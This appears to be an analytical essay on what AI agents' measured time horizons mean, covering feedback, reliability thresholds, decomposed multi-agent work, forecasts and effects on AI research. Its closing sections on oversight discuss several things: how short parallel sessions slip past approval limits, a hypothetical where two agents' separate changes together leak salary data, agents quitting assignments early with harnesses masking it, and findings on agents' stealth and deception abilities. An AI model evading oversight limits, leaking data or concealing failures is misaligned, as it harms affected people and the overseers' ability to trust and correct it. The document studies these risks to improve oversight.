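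Agents may have already reached a month-long time horizon on some kinds of work. In its *June 2026 progress report*, METR (2026) found that agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimated that, as of March 2026, the 50% horizon was between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas. He assumed the agents could spend about as much money as a person would cost. At the time, the longest horizon on METR's own tasks was about 12 hours.

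### Jobs that involve other people

In his January note for METR, Kwa warned against guessing what a horizon of months or years would mean. All of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. He asked whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. Kwa said there was no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person.

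METR's November 2026 collection adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. These tasks make the collection more realistic, but an agent can also do an open-ended task alone, so Kwa's question still matters.

Feedback is also hard to fit into a fast run. An engineer on the payroll project might meet the manager once a week. At the second meeting, the manager mentions that two clerks tried an early version and could not find the overtime screen. An agent that finishes in 17 hours never learns this unless it stops and waits for the clerks to try the program, which makes the project take weeks again. Otherwise, it delivers a month's worth of work based on what everyone understood on the first day. A test that states every requirement at the start measures only work done without this kind of feedback.

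A one-month time horizon would not show that an agent could run the payroll department for a month. Halfway through, the sales team might change its bonus scheme and the colleague who understands pensions might go on leave. A mistake in the tax table might go unnoticed until employees complain after payday, and the agent would have to connect their complaints with a decision it made three weeks earlier. Yet the work might take a person only 20 hours, spread over the month, which makes it a much shorter task than writing the program when measured by human task time.

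An agent that lacks background information can fail at even very short tasks. In 2025, an Epoch AI essay examined why people still wrote their own emails when AI had a time horizon of about an hour. The writer went through emails he had received and considered what an AI would need to answer them. To reply to a message about a possible job, it would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free, and to follow up on a conversation, it would need to know what was said. Access to a calendar would easily supply some of this information, but recording every conversation in an office would raise privacy and security problems. Many month-long jobs consist largely of such messages.

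A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that estimated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a system with a one-month horizon would have an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of only about 70 hours.

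Epoch AI's essay estimated that raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% shortens the horizon roughly a hundredfold, so a month-long horizon at 50% would be less than two hours at 99%. That estimate is very uncertain. Kwa says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in the scoring.

Work that passes automatic tests may still not be good enough to use. METR (2025) gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked but was not usable as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Newer agents are much more capable, but Greenblatt's also produced low-quality code in 2026. An agent with a one-month horizon under automatic scoring could therefore have a shorter horizon if the standard were work that a client would accept unchanged.

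*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay on forecasting AI progress, sets out an argument that all these gaps will close at about the same time. To complete a month-long task, an agent needs to plan, divide the work, and notice and correct its own mistakes. Once it has those skills, it may be ready for projects of any size. One proponent of a similar view said the claim was mostly about a "true" time horizon rather than the one METR measures. The distinction matters because a system can pass METR's test by having a harness do the planning or by working only on tasks with good tests. The argument is much stronger for an agent that reliably completes many kinds of month-long work.

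### Running for months on short tasks

An agent with a short horizon can also run for months. Suppose the payroll firm has an agent answer employees' questions, each of which would take a clerk ten minutes. If the agent has a one-hour horizon and its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as in METR's data, it will answer roughly four in five correctly. It could do this for half a year without needing to remember previous days' questions. By METR's rule, it would have done a ten-minute task thousands of times.

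The agent could even stay coherent for all six months. If it keeps a log of known faults and gives every employee consistent advice, it is following one evolving plan throughout. It may still fail at any programming job that takes a person a day. The simulated vending machine business is similar, since each order is easy but keeping track of the whole business is hard.

A time horizon also doesn't show whether an agent gets better or worse during a run. Zhao proposes testing this by varying the length of a single task. Researchers could, for example, ask for versions of the payroll program with 5, 10 and 20 similar modules. If an agent made more mistakes in the twentieth module than in the fifth, and the modules were equally hard, its performance would be declining.

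### One system on seven measures

A hypothetical system completes half of all self-contained jobs the size of the payroll program. On a typical successful job, six agents work in parallel for ten hours, in sessions of up to two hours. A person steps in four times, for half an hour each time. Computing costs $2,200 and the person's time costs $300, while an engineer at $150 an hour would charge about $25,000 for the same job.

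| Measure | Imagined system | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time | 167 hours | The system can do a job that takes a newcomer to the project a month |
| Decomposed time horizon | 8 hours | A relay of people who each stay for one day could do the same work |
| Longest session | 2 hours | No agent had to rely on its own context for more than two hours |
| Run time | 10 hours | The client can have the program the next morning |
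| Number of agents | 6 | The work could be divided among at least some parallel workers |
| Human interventions | 4, taking 2 hours in total | The system still needed some help |
| Cost as a share of human cost | 10% | A successful job is much cheaper than hiring an engineer |

The agents worked up to 60 hours in total. The group is nearly 17 times as fast as an engineer, but each agent is only about three times as fast, counting time spent waiting or redoing work.

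The cost figure should include failed attempts. If half the jobs fail and each failure costs as much as a success, the firm pays for two attempts on average per finished program, or 20% of the human cost, assuming retrying works.

A very different system could have the same horizon. A single agent might work on the payroll program for 150 hours in one session, without help. That would be much better evidence of long coherence. None of the seven measures shows whether either system could run the payroll department. To find out, someone would have to put each system in charge of the department for a few months, while the rules, staff and complaints change as they normally do.

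The number of interventions can mislead too. Kwa expects that when an AI needs half as many interventions, each one will probably take more human work, because the failures that remain are more complicated. If the four half-hour interventions became two of 90 minutes each, the system would look more independent but need three hours of human help instead of two.

### From a week to a month

Moving from a 40-hour horizon to a 167-hour one roughly quadruples the human task time. How large an improvement that is depends on how much harder month-long tasks are for AI than week-long ones, which human time alone does not measure.

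In Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, tasks became barely harder for AI as the time they took humans rose from two to 30 minutes. A system with a 15-minute horizon was therefore only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon at every task length they examined. Elsewhere on the scale, a similar ratio between horizons meant a much larger improvement.

Their correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fell in the flat region. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success rates. But the tasks they analysed went up to only about 30 hours, and the researchers see no reason why longer tasks must follow the same line. If the line is flat between a week and a month, a small improvement could take the best models from a week-long horizon to a month-long one, and reaching a month would mean little. If it is steep there, horizons could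 seem to stall while the models kept improving at the same rate.

METR's chart may be a good record of how fast models are improving even where the number of hours is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a separate ability score for each system without converting ability into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996).

Forecasts are sensitive to this uncertainty. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model includes a setting for whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Changing that setting can move the predicted arrival of AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

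### Large effects from short horizons

The commenter who proposed the decomposed time horizon suggested that if agents do long tasks mostly by splitting them, AI could have large effects while its decomposed horizon was still short, perhaps no longer than in April 2026. Companies would need to train models on a wider range of work and put a lot of effort into setting up each use.

Work that divides easily would speed up most, and agents would do best on tasks close to their training, because they would learn less on the job than people do. People would also stay closely involved until later in the process. The commenter expected that there would probably be less reason to worry early on about misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The commenter did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that an agent with a two-hour assignment and little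 knowledge of the project has little chance to carry out a long plan of its own.

Greenblatt broadly agreed but had reservations about the new measure. He argued that a one-week decomposed horizon could speed up AI research a lot, whereas a one-week horizon in METR's sense would be much less important. A short decomposed horizon is therefore not reassuring in itself. He also thought the measure made AI's effects harder to predict, because nobody knows how much a heavily divided project can achieve with far more labour. He suggested instead using ordinary time horizons, estimated separately for different kinds of task.

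The size of the effect on AI research depends partly on how much of that research suits agents of this kind. Greenblatt's examples of suitable work include writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise description and building internal tools. But most research at AI companies needs either expensive experiments or good judgment. So he expected excellent performance on easily checked software alone to bring a moderate speedup, after which the companies would soon hit another limit.

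METR estimated that AI had helped roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic by October 2026, which suggests that the effects are already large. The best public models at the time had a horizon of about a work week, though Anthropic's unreleased models may have had a longer one. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which counts somewhat against Greenblatt's expectation. But METR says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

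Another reader of Greenblatt's essay thought AI might mostly bring forward discoveries that were already close. With today's computing power, results that would have taken two years might arrive sooner, while those that would have taken 15 years might arrive at almost the same time as before. If so, doubling the current pace of discovery would not show that agents could sustain the harder projects.

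### Overseeing short, fast, parallel runs

Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any agent that will run for more than a day. The imagined system would do a month of human work without needing approval, because its sessions last two hours and the whole job takes ten. A limit on the total hours that all the agents work would cover more of this activity, as would a rule about particular actions, such as sending a payment.

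Reviewing the work is harder when it arrives so quickly. If checking a program takes a tenth as long as a person would take to write it, one night's output needs 17 hours of review, or about two working days. A firm that ran ten such projects a night would need around 20 reviewers.

Frequent handoffs make some of the work easier to review. In the imagined job, each of the roughly 30 sessions leaves notes and saved code that a person or another model can inspect before the next begins. A single 150-hour session might have no such stopping points. But the notes contain only what the agent chose to record, so reviewers also need the full log of its actions.

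Checking every session separately is not enough either. One agent might copy salary records into a test folder, and another might set up automatic backups of that folder to an outside server. Each change looks reasonable alone, but together they leak everyone's salary. This can happen without either agent planning it or staying coherent for more than two hours, so somebody also has to check the combined result, much as the safety lead did in the experiments on teams of agents.

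Harnesses can also make agents look more reliable than they are. Greenblatt's agents sometimes stopped working before they finished their assignments, which he regards as a mild form of misalignment, and his harness mostly made up for it. Anyone who sees only the finished program will not know how often the agents stopped early. The same tendency could matter more where the harness does not catch it, so overseers should record the failures that the harness repairs.

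METR's June report found that agents from early 2026 were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary than at engineering. This is some evidence that early systems were not very good at deceiving their overseers, which supports the commenter's guess that there is less to worry about early on, but models have improved a great deal since. A company that waited for a one-month horizon before testing for these abilities could miss when they first appear, since an agent may need only a few hours to hide something.
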